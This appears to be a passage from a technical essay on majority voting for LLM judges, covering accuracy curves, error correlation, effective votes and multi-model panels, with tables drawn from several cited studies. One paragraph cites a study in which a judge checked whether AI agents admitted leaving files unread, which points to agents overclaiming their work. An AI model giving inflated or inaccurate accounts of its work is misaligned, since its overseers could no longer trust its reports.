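Dadkhahi and colleagues tested the method on two translation tasks, with labels from a majority of six human ratings, and on six tasks from RewardBench 2. For the RewardBench 2 tasks, they paired responses marked as accepted or rejected in the benchmark. An accepted response wins against a rejected one, and two responses with the same mark count as a tie. The table gives the mean absolute error for gemini-2.5-flash, where lower is better. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, shows the error from labelling every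 item a tie.

| Task | Majority, N = 4 | Majority, N = 12 | Fitted, N = 4 | Fitted, N = 12 | Always "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.671 | 0.648 | 0.591 | 0.588 | 0.763 |
| Chinese–English | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.506 | 0.497 | 0.817 |
| Factuality | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.487 | 0.451 | 0.467 |
| Focus | 0.394 | 0.403 | 0.332 | 0.287 | 0.505 |
| Math | 0.360 | 0.384 | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.502 |
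| Precise instruction following | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.451 | 0.414 | 0.500 |
| Safety | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.502 |
| Ties | 0.155 | 0.158 | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.284 |

Increasing the number of votes from four to twelve improved the fitted method on all eight tasks. It also improved majority voting on the two translation tasks but made it worse on the six RewardBench 2 tasks. The same happened on those six tasks with two other judges, gpt-oss-120b and qwen3-next-80b, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

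On Factuality, labelling everything a tie (last column) easily beats majority voting and also beats the fitted method with four votes. Much of the fitted method's improvement there comes from learning that ties are common, rather than from interpreting the votes well. On Focus, Math and Safety, the fitted method with twelve votes is far better than always answering "tie", so the votes clearly add information.

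Dadkhahi and colleagues note the decline in majority voting but do not directly explain it, though they do analyze its labels on two tasks. On Factuality, majority voting labelled about 6% of items as ties, but 53% were. On Chinese–English translation, it labelled about 49% as ties, but only 18% were. The prompts probably contribute to this difference, because the translation prompt makes a tie the default answer and the RewardBench 2 prompt used for Factuality does not. The accuracy in this analysis matches the results for twelve votes, so the analysis doesn't show how often four votes produced a tie.

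How even splits are handled could explain the pattern. A judge that votes A 70% of the time and B otherwise will split 2–2 on 26% of items with four votes, but 6–6 on only 8% with twelve. If an even split counts as a tie, four votes produce more tie labels than twelve. That helps on RewardBench 2, where at least about half the items are ties, and hurts on the translation tasks, where fewer than a quarter are.

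The published numbers are consistent with wins for A or B, some of them wrong, replacing ties as votes are added. Choosing the wrong winner counts as an error of 2 and every other mistake as an error of 1, so the share of items with the wrong winner equals the mean absolute error minus the share of wrong labels. With majority voting, the share of items with the wrong winner stayed level or rose slightly on all eight tasks between four and twelve votes. On Factuality, it rose from 6.5% to 7.1%.

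But the paper does not say how it labels a 2–2 split, and tie labels could become rarer for another reason. As N grows, the majority label more often matches the judge's most common vote for each item. On Factuality, that vote is rarely a tie, even when the answers are equal. With only four votes, tie votes sometimes win by chance. Both explanations predict fewer tie labels at N = 12, and telling them apart would require knowing the number of 2–2 splits at N = 4.

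## How accuracy changes as votes are added

Take an item with two possible verdicts, and let q be the probability that a single vote matches the human label. If the votes are independent draws and N is odd, the majority label is right whenever more than half the votes are right. The chance of that is

P(N, q) = Σⱼ C(N, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)^(N−j), for j from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the N votes are right. With three votes and q = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time.

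| q | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 11 | N = 21 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 | 0.974 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.078 | 0.026 | 0 |

Adding votes makes the majority more likely to match the judge's usual answer on each item, whether that answer is right or wrong. If a single vote has probability q = 0.3 of being right, a majority of five is right only about half as often.

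The same curve applies to simulated annotators if each call draws its own labelled examples at random and the method counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. In that case, q is an average over all the sets of examples that a call might draw.

### Why each extra vote adds less

Two more votes can change the label only if the current lead is a single vote and both new votes go to the side that is behind. At q = 0.7, going from three votes to five raises accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. The right verdict is behind 2–1 after three votes with probability 0.189, and both new votes are right with probability 0.49, so the label is corrected 9.3% of the time. The right verdict is ahead 2–1 with probability 0.441, and both new votes are wrong with probability 0.09, so a correct label becomes wrong 4.0% of the time.

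Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the general formula. Going from N votes to N + 2 changes accuracy by

C(N, m) · [q(1 − q)]ᵐ · (2q − 1), with m = (N + 1)/2

The last factor determines whether adding votes raises accuracy (q above ½) or lowers it (q below ½). The product of the other factors shrinks as N grows, so each added pair of votes changes accuracy by less than the pair before. It shrinks quickly when q is near 0 or 1 and slowly when q is near ½. At q = 0.9, a majority of five votes is already right about 99% of the time, while at q = 0.55 a majority of 21 is still wrong about a third of the time.

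If a coin flip settles ties, adding a vote to an odd number raises the cost without improving accuracy. Four votes are exactly as accurate as three, and six as accurate as five. The exception is when half the votes are collected with each answer order, which cancels position bias.

### A mixed set of items

In real datasets, a judge's accuracy varies from item to item. Suppose a judge is always right on 70% of items, right 70% of the time on another 20%, and right 30% of the time on the last 10%. One vote per item gives an accuracy of 0.870. Three votes give 0.878, five give 0.884 and 11 give 0.892.

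The improvement is small because the judge already gets 70% of the items right every time, and losses on the hard group cancel half of what voting gains on the middle group. As votes are added, accuracy approaches 0.900, the share of items on which the judge is right more than half the time. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that this share is the limit for any mix of items, with items on which the judge is right exactly half the time counting as half.

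Single-vote accuracy is a poor predictor of how much voting will help. A judge that is right 75% of the time on every item reaches 84% accuracy with three votes and approaches 100% with many. A judge that is always right on 80% of items and always wrong on the rest stays at 80% however many votes are added, so it is more accurate than the first judge with one vote but less accurate with three. Liu observed such a reversal between models on text-classification tasks, and also showed that two calls per labelled item are enough to put bounds on the curve of accuracy against number of votes.

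Accuracy can also rise and then fall. Suppose q is 0.9 on 60% of items and 0.4 on the other 40%:

| | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 7 | N = 11 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.698 | 0.600 |

Accuracy on easy items makes nearly all its gains in the first few votes, while accuracy on hard items, where the chance of a correct vote is closer to ½, keeps falling for much longer. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) worked out when this happens for a mix of two kinds of item. Liu notes that GPT-3.5 followed the pattern on multiple-choice physics questions, and that in another experiment a GPT-4-Turbo judge got slightly worse as votes were added.

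### Tests against human labels

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes/no rubrics about the work of AI agents. Some cover research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens, and others cover records of coding sessions, averaging about 49,000. Two groups of people independently labelled every rubric, and the researchers rechecked the evidence wherever the groups disagreed.

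In the voting test, six judges each ran nine times at temperature 1 on a fixed 20% of the items. The score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on satisfied rubrics and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. This score is then averaged over four rubric categories. This table shows the change in points compared with a single vote.

| Judge | Research, N = 3 | Research, N = 5 | Research, N = 9 | Coding, N = 3 | Coding, N = 5 | Coding, N = 9 |
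|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.8 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Average | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

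Most of the average gain in accuracy comes by the third vote, and Peng and colleagues suggest starting with three to five votes. Voting helped more on coding, where they think the judges' verdicts vary more from call to call. Seed 2.0 Pro, whose overall coding score varied least between runs, gained almost nothing.

Adding votes can lower accuracy on hard items. Peng and colleagues examined the coding rubrics on which GPT-OSS-120B was right in fewer than half of its nine runs, which made up 19.8% of the total. On these, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, a majority of three 6.5% and a majority of five 4.4%. A majority of nine was never right, because the group was defined as the rubrics on which most of those same nine runs were wrong.

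These losses alone can't explain the 3.6-point drop. Going from 10.5% to zero on a fifth of the rubrics lowers ordinary accuracy by only about two percentage points, and voting improved the other four-fifths. The drop is probably larger because balanced accuracy gives extra weight to unsatisfied rubrics, which are rare in the coding set, and because the judge's consistent mistakes are concentrated on those rubrics.

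That weighting also makes the coding scores sensitive to single verdicts. The 20% sample has about 169 coding rubrics, perhaps 29 of them unsatisfied. If the unsatisfied ones are spread evenly, the smallest category has three, and one changed verdict there moves the overall score by about four points. Differences of a point or two between five votes and nine are therefore weak evidence about any particular judge. The early gain is more convincing because it appears for all six judges on coding and for five of six on research.

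Haldar and Hockenmaier found similar gains on SummaC, a benchmark of machine-written summaries. They ran three open-weight judges three times each and compared the balanced accuracy of single runs, the majority vote of the three runs, and a run without random sampling.

| Judge | Single run, average | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
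| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

For the DeepSeek and Qwen judges, the majority vote was more accurate than the best of the three runs. Turning off sampling made every run produce the same verdicts, but accuracy was slightly lower than that of the average sampled run.

Llama's verdicts were by far the least consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 between its own runs, against 0.63 for the DeepSeek judge, but it gained no more from voting than the other judges did. Voting improves accuracy only on items where a judge is right more often than wrong. Llama's balanced accuracy was 59%, where guessing scores 50%, so there are probably many items where it is not.

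In other studies, the gains are smaller. In *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), a judge decided whether transcripts had the same meaning as a reference, checking each pair in both directions. Its correlation with human scores rose from 0.854 with one round to 0.863 with three, and five or seven rounds did no better overall. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of 419 comparisons, Yang and colleagues recorded accuracies of 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% for Qwen3-1.7B with one, three and five votes. The total gain is about eight items, and they attribute its small size to correlated errors.

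Voting may also barely change accuracy. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on questions about legal documents. This task is classification rather than judging, but the arithmetic of voting is the same. On 30 questions, taking the majority of three votes changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, because voting overruled some correct answers as well as some wrong ones.

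The same ceiling appears when researchers pool verdicts over many items to decide which of two AI systems is better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) took 23 pairs of systems for which people had a clear preference and measured how many verdicts were needed to reproduce that preference at least 95% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. GPT-6 Luna missed the 95% target on 16 pairs at every sample size tested, and Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer and larger than Haiku 4.5, missed it on eight. When a judge is biased toward the system people liked less, adding verdicts makes the pooled result more likely to favor that system.

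### Agreement with the judge's own majority

Some researchers measure something that needs no human labels: how often a vote matches the verdict that the same judge gives most often. Yagubyan defines an item's flip rate as the share of votes that differ from the majority:

flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict) / N

A judge that votes 40–10 has a flip rate of 20%. The maximum is 50% with two possible verdicts, but the rate can go higher if ties are allowed as a third verdict.

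Yagubyan asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but few questions were near that average. It averaged 2.9% on about half of the questions and 23.6% on the rest, and reached 56% on one reasoning question. This is a stress test because the answers were deliberately close in quality.

Yagubyan writes that about one evaluation in seven would change on a re-run. This understates the instability, because the flip rate measures how often a single vote differs from the majority, not how often two single votes differ from each other. If a judge's votes split 80–20, a vote differs from the majority 20% of the time, but two votes differ from each other 32% of the time.

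Newer judges are also unstable on only a few items. When Ayyagari re-ran Gemini 2.5 Pro at temperature zero on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the flip rate was 4.9% overall but about 40% on items where the verdict changed at least once. Those items must therefore make up about an eighth of the total, and repeated votes make no difference to the rest.

To find out how many votes are enough, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 votes on each question and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. One vote matched 86.6% of the time, which is 100% minus the flip rate, within simulation noise. It took three votes to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the unstable half of the questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and 50 votes did not reach 95%.

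Some of those unstable questions may have no clear majority. If a judge gives one answer 55% of the time and the other 45%, a majority vote over 51 judgments picks the more common answer only about 76% of the time. Hundreds of votes would eventually show which answer is more common, but a tie might describe the judge's answers better.

Yagubyan describes every mismatch as an "incorrect" outcome. By that definition, a 100-question benchmark has about 14 incorrect outcomes with one vote per question, ten with three votes and five with 11. But the study has no human labels for these questions, so "incorrect" can only mean different from the judge's own 50-vote majority.

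The mixed set from earlier shows how far apart the two measures can be:

| | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 11 | N = 21 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the judge's long-run majority | 0.910 | 0.935 | 0.951 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Matches the human label | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

With 21 votes, fewer than 1% of labels are "incorrect" in Yagubyan's sense, but more than 10% disagree with the human labels. On the hard items, where q = 0.3, going from one vote to 11 raises agreement with the judge's majority from 70% to 92% but lowers agreement with the human label from 30% to 8%.

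Yagubyan's own data rule out reading "incorrect" as "different from the right verdict". The two judges' 50-vote majorities disagreed on seven of the 29 questions. If each question has one right verdict, at least one judge is wrong on each of those seven, so the judges' average error rate after 50 votes is at least 12% (7 of 58 verdicts), more than double the 5% that Yagubyan gives for 11 votes.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how well LLM judges agreed with themselves and with human raters on the same items. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97% of the answers, and Qwen did so on 92%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine human raters, although the raters agreed almost perfectly with one another. Averaging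 three nearly identical scores could not have closed this gap, and the same would be true for current judges. The size of the gap may not carry over, however, because these are old models judging the output of an even older one.

### Why recommendations run from 3 to 24 votes

The recommendation of three to five votes comes from a study that measures agreement with people, where accuracy soon levels off below 100%. Yagubyan's figure of 11 votes comes from a curve that approaches 100% by design, so more votes can always reach a higher target. Yagubyan recommends a minimum of ten votes, with 20 for published results and 50 for decisions such as a model release.

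*Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues at Spotify, 2025) reports that accuracy stops improving beyond 24 votes, 12 in each answer order. This is the highest such number from a study with outside labels. Three unnamed models chose between two search results or two chatbot answers. The paper doesn't include the curve of accuracy against number of votes, so most of the improvement may come much earlier.

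Position bias and a low temperature could explain why their plateau comes so late. At a temperature of 0.1, a judge rarely departs from its usual answer. Suppose it always picks the better answer when that answer comes first, but only 10% of the time when it comes second. With equal numbers of votes in each order, the better answer can never lose, but the result is a tie unless the judge picks it at least once when it comes second. The probability of a tie is 90% with two votes, 73% with six and 28% with 24. Extra votes help by breaking these ties, which takes more votes than averaging out ordinary random errors.

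In the Spotify data, for every model and dataset, the judge gave the same verdict all 12 times in at least one of the two orders on at least 93% of pairs. Vardasbi and colleagues therefore tried calling the judge once in each order and repeating only until one answer took the lead. This matched the accuracy of 24 votes with an average of 3.1 to 9.4 calls, depending on the model and task. The 24 votes are better treated as a maximum for pairs on which the verdicts stay tied than as a number that every pair needs.

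| Study | Number of votes | What the votes have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 3 to 5 | Human labels |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | 3, with no larger majority reported | Human labels |
| Vardasbi and colleagues | Up to 24, or about 3 to 9 on average with early stopping | Human relevance labels and recorded preferences |
| Yagubyan | 11 for a 95% match | The judge's own 50-vote majority |

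The number of votes needed depends as much on the judge as on the measure of accuracy. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether AI agents had admitted to leaving files unread, and collected eight votes on each of 774 cases. All eight votes agreed in 91% of cases, and a single vote matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so one vote is enough to meet Yagubyan's 95% standard. The 97.7% figure is slightly inflated because each vote counts toward the majority it is compared with, and the task may be easier than choosing between two good answers. The figure also doesn't show how often all eight votes were wrong.

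## Why repeated votes share the same errors

Voting can't correct errors that a judge makes on the same items every time. Extra votes therefore help less when one wrong vote strongly predicts another on the same item.

### Error correlation and effective votes

To measure this, call the judge twice on every item in a human-labelled set, and score each call 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it does not. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two scores:

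ρ = (ν − μ²) / [μ · (1 − μ)]

where μ is single-call accuracy and ν is the share of items on which both calls are right. If every item is equally hard for the judge, ν equals μ² and ρ is 0. If the judge is always right on some items and always wrong on the rest, ν equals μ and ρ is 1.

The calls' scores are correlated, even though the calls do not influence each other, because some items are harder for this judge than others. One wrong vote is therefore a sign of a hard item. For example, the mixed set from the previous section, where the judge was always right on 70% of items and unreliable on the rest, has μ = 0.870 and ν = 0.807, which gives ρ = 0.44.

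A formula from survey statistics converts ρ into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average score would vary as much as the average of N correlated votes. If the correlation between votes is ρ = 0.7, five calls give 5/(1 + 4 × 0.7), or about 1.3 effective votes. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, about 1.4 here.

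| ρ | N = 3 | N = 5 | N = 9 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

For a panel, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts ρ at 0.3 to 0.5 for different language models. This correlation limits a panel of any size to two or three effective votes, so the paper uses three-judge panels.

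The effective number describes how much the average score varies, but it does not determine how accurate the majority label is. Voting can help one judge and hurt another with the same μ and ρ. With μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, Liu's bounds allow a majority of three to be right from 77.5% to 84.2% of the time.

### Liu's two-call test

A user can check whether voting is certain to help with the same pairs of calls. In Liu's test, the user labels a validation set, calls the judge twice on each item, and finds the proportions of items with both calls right, exactly one right, and both wrong. Voting is certain to help if three votes would beat one for every mix of easy and hard items that could have produced those proportions. This is true only if pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong.

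To see why, look at the items where the first call was wrong. Half of the one-right pairs start with the wrong call, and so do all of the both-wrong pairs. If D is the share of one-right pairs and W the share of both-wrong pairs, the chance that a repeat call corrects a wrong one is

(D/2) / (D/2 + W)

This is above one half exactly when D is more than 2W.

The boundary is one half because of the worst case for voting, in which the judge is always right on some items and has the same chance b of being right on all the others. Every error comes from the second group, so b is the correction rate above. Voting changes nothing in the first group and helps the second only if b is above one half. Liu proves that no other mix with the same proportions gains less from three votes.

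The correction rate also equals μ(1 − ρ). Requiring it to be above one half gives the equivalent condition, for μ above one half:

ρ < 1 − 1/(2μ)

A judge with accuracy μ = 0.8 can pass only if its error correlation ρ is below 0.375. This threshold rises only to 0.5 as μ approaches 1, so a judge with an error correlation of 0.5 or more can't pass, however accurate it is.

A judge that fails may still gain from voting. In the mixed set above, the judge narrowly fails because 12.6% of pairs have one right answer and 6.7% have none, but three votes raise accuracy from 87.0% to 87.8%. Three votes can't change accuracy by more than D/2, so voting has almost no effect if two calls almost never disagree.

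Liu tried the test with small open-weight models on two yes/no tasks: whether two questions are duplicates, and whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model and task | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Passes? | Measured gain from three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, duplicates, temperature 2 | 2,868 | 2,310 | 966 | Yes | +3.2 points |
| Phi-4-mini, answers, temperature 2, varied wording | 3,665 | 1,770 | 709 | Yes | +4.7 points |
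| Qwen2.5-7B, answers, temperature 0.2 | 6,869 | 51 | 1,272 | No | +0.01 points |

For the first two rows, the guaranteed gain was only about 0.7 points after allowing for sampling error, so the guarantee is cautious. Passing also does not show that the judge is good. On the items used to measure the Phi-4-mini gain, one call with a fixed prompt reached 84.3%, higher than the 81.2% reached by three votes with varied wording.

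Liu also ran 18 settings with fixed prompts, combining three models, three temperatures and the two tasks. None meets the pass mark based on its estimated μ and ρ, but the six with ρ below 0.65 still gained between 0.9 and 1.7 points from three votes. The 12 with ρ above 0.70 gained at most 0.12. In practice, ρ seems to predict the size of the gain better than the pass mark does.

Raising the temperature lowers ρ, but it can reduce single-call accuracy by more than voting recovers. On the duplicates task, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 cut ρ from 0.87 to 0.23 and changed the effect of five votes from a 0.06-point loss in accuracy to a 2.57-point gain. But single-call accuracy fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, so five votes at the high temperature were still less accurate than one at the low temperature.

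The test needs a fairly large validation set. In the first row of the table, D exceeds 2W by six percentage points. Liu had 6,144 pairs, but with 500 the standard error of that margin would be about 4.5 points, too large to establish that D exceeds 2W. Both calls must also be fresh, because a server that returns a cached answer makes the two answers identical, and ρ then appears to be 1 regardless of how the judge would have answered the second time.

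### Several votes from one judge

Yang and colleagues measured ρ on LLMBar, the set of tricky comparisons, by sampling judges repeatedly at temperature 0.7. It was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. Five votes therefore amount to about 1.0 effective votes from a Qwen3 judge and 1.3 to 1.4 from a MiniMax judge, and none of these values can pass Liu's test.

They then predicted the accuracy of a majority vote from ρ and single-vote accuracy p. The binomial curve assumes the same chance of a correct vote on every item. Their beta-binomial model instead lets that chance, q, vary between items according to a beta distribution:

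q ~ Beta(p·s, (1 − p)·s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

The average of q is p, and s controls the spread. When ρ is near 1, s is near 0 and almost all items have q close to 0 or 1. When ρ is near 0, s is large and every item has q close to p. The predicted accuracy is the binomial curve averaged over this distribution. For a judge with p = 0.8, the model gives:

| ρ | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
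| 0 (independent) | 80.0% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.4 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 83.3% |
| 0.7 | 80.0% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The correction worked well on real votes. Assuming that votes were independent gave a median error in predicted accuracy of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of comparisons. The beta-binomial model reduced these to 0.8 and 0.4 points, and its largest error was below two points.

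The model can't produce an accuracy curve that rises and then falls as votes are added, although some mixes of items do. If p is above one half, the beta distribution always puts more weight on items with a given q above one half, such as 0.7, than on items with 1 − q, in this case 0.3, so adding votes raises accuracy. If p is below one half, the weights reverse and adding votes lowers accuracy.

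Under the model, adding votes should slightly lower the accuracy of a judge that is right less than half the time, and with ρ this high the predicted fall is less than 0.01. The LLMBar scores of Qwen3-1.7B mentioned earlier instead rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five.

The rise probably occurs because the one-vote score comes from a different temperature. Yang and colleagues ran single judges at 0.1 and same-model juries at 0.7, and the one-vote score of 0.463 matches the score they report for Qwen3-1.7B as a single judge. Liu's bounds also support this explanation. With p = 0.463 and ρ between 0.944 and 0.972, three votes could add at most 0.7 to 1.3 points even with the most favourable mix of items, and the reported rise is 1.2. The first step is a change of only five items, which the difference in temperature could easily produce. The series is therefore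 weak evidence that voting helped this judge.

### Panels of different models

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested whether different models make different mistakes, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets, where the target was the majority label of 100 people. They also chose the better answer on 1,000 items from RewardBench.

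| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel roughly matched its best member on MNLI and did worse on the other three. The average correlation between two judges' errors on MNLI was 0.39, well below the values for repeated calls to one judge in Yang and colleagues' tests. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but nine calls to one of the MiniMax judges would give about 1.4 effective votes, compared with 2.2 for the nine models. Mixing models reduces the overlap in errors, but it also brings in weaker judges, and the extra independence did not make up for them.

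Comparing the panel with its best judge sets a high bar, because a user needs human labels to know which judge is best. The judges' average accuracy on MNLI, calculated from the error rates that Kohli lists, is 67.5%, which is 4.5 points below the panel's. A user with no labels would therefore gain from using the panel instead of picking a judge at random, but one with a few hundred labels would probably do better to find the strongest judge.

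Unanimous verdicts were much less reliable than they would be if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges chose the same label on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

Some of this shared error could come from the labels. If the human label is wrong or close to a coin flip, judges that agree with each other will appear to err together. Kohli checked the 179 items on which at least 80% of the human annotators agreed. On those items, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, up from 2.18 on the full set but still far from nine, so ambiguous labels explain at most a small part of the shared error.

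Changing the prompts or the method of combining votes had little effect. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for chain-of-thought reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or using Dawid and Skene's method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent.

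Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, but also between models that are individually accurate. In Kohli's panel, accuracy seems to have had the stronger effect. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, but the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93.

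Larger panels have the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same three inference tasks and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They had more success changing the members of a small panel. Starting with the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced one or two with models whose errors overlapped less. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, even though the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy and the judges they replaced ranked in the top six. They chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

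Many of these models are old, but recent ones also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three current low-cost LLM judges with a classifier that scores rubrics. The four agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of ordered ratings. The language models also repeated 96% of the classifier's most confident errors. A shared tendency to rate lower than people do could produce much of that agreement.

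### The nine judgments in SLR-EVAL

*SLR-EVAL* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for flaws in software design proposals, reports a more favourable result for voting. Three models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each judge three times whether an agent's answer satisfies each criterion in a rubric. The nine judgments per criterion therefore combine repeated votes from the same model with votes from different models.

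Two people independently labelled 852 criteria. The majority of nine agreed with both of them more often than a single judgment did.

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgment, average | 91.3% | 88.5% |
| Majority of nine | 92.4% | 89.7% |

The gains of 1.1 and 1.2 points are consistent with Kohli's result, because *SLR-EVAL* compares the majority with the average judgment, and Kohli's panel also beat its average member. The published *SLR-EVAL* comparison does not separate the effect of using three models from that of calling each one three times. It also does not show whether the best of the three models would have done as well alone.

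A rough calculation suggests that the nine judgments share many of their errors. Any two judgments agree on 94.1% of criteria across the whole benchmark. When two judgments disagree on a yes/no criterion, exactly one is right, so about 5.9% of pairs contain one right and one wrong judgment. If that rate also holds for the 852 criteria, ρ is about 0.63 against Reviewer 1 and 0.71 against Reviewer 2. Nine judgments would then amount to between 1.3 and 1.5 effective votes. Mistakes by the reviewers inflate these values of ρ. On the 763 criteria where the two reviewers agreed, the majority vote matched them 95.8% of the time.

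In most of the remaining errors, the majority was too strict. On all 32 criteria where it contradicted both reviewers, it withheld credit that they had given. If every judge is too strict, adding more votes would not correct those errors.

### Votes based on different evidence

Errors can also overlap less when the votes are based on different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers in city council meetings from three inputs: a fixed set of examples, examples chosen by time, and a sliding window of the recording. The three versions were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7% accurate. That is one point better than the best version, but the majority would have been about 94% accurate if the errors had been independent.

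In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), seven LLM judges decided whether each of 3,241 programs was correct, and their majority was right 82.4% of the time. Of the majority's 569 errors, 370 came from votes of 5–2 or wider. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points when the judge was chosen at random, and by 3.2 points, to 85.6%, when the judge was always chosen from the majority side.

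With random replacement, the effective number of votes changed by −0.04, with a margin of error that includes zero, so it did not reflect the improvement. One new vote can change the label only when the count is 4–3. This happened on 16% of programs, and accuracy on those rose by 11 points. Averaging over all programs hides a gain concentrated in so few of them. The tests also had an advantage that most evidence lacks. Shu defined a correct program as one that passes the full set of tests, so a partial run could never reject a correct program. Without any judges, the tests were right 87.6% of the time.

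## How vote shares decide which items are judged

Majority voting can't correct an error that the votes have in common, but the vote share may still show which verdicts are likely to be wrong. Jung and colleagues use the term "selective evaluation" for abstaining whenever confidence falls below a set threshold.

This table scales the earlier invented example up to 500 labelled items:

| Votes accepted | Items judged | Coverage | Disagreements with the human label | Human agreement | Upper bound on disagreement |
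|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 200 | 40% | 20 | 90% | 13.3% |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 300 | 60% | 45 | 85% | 18.0% |
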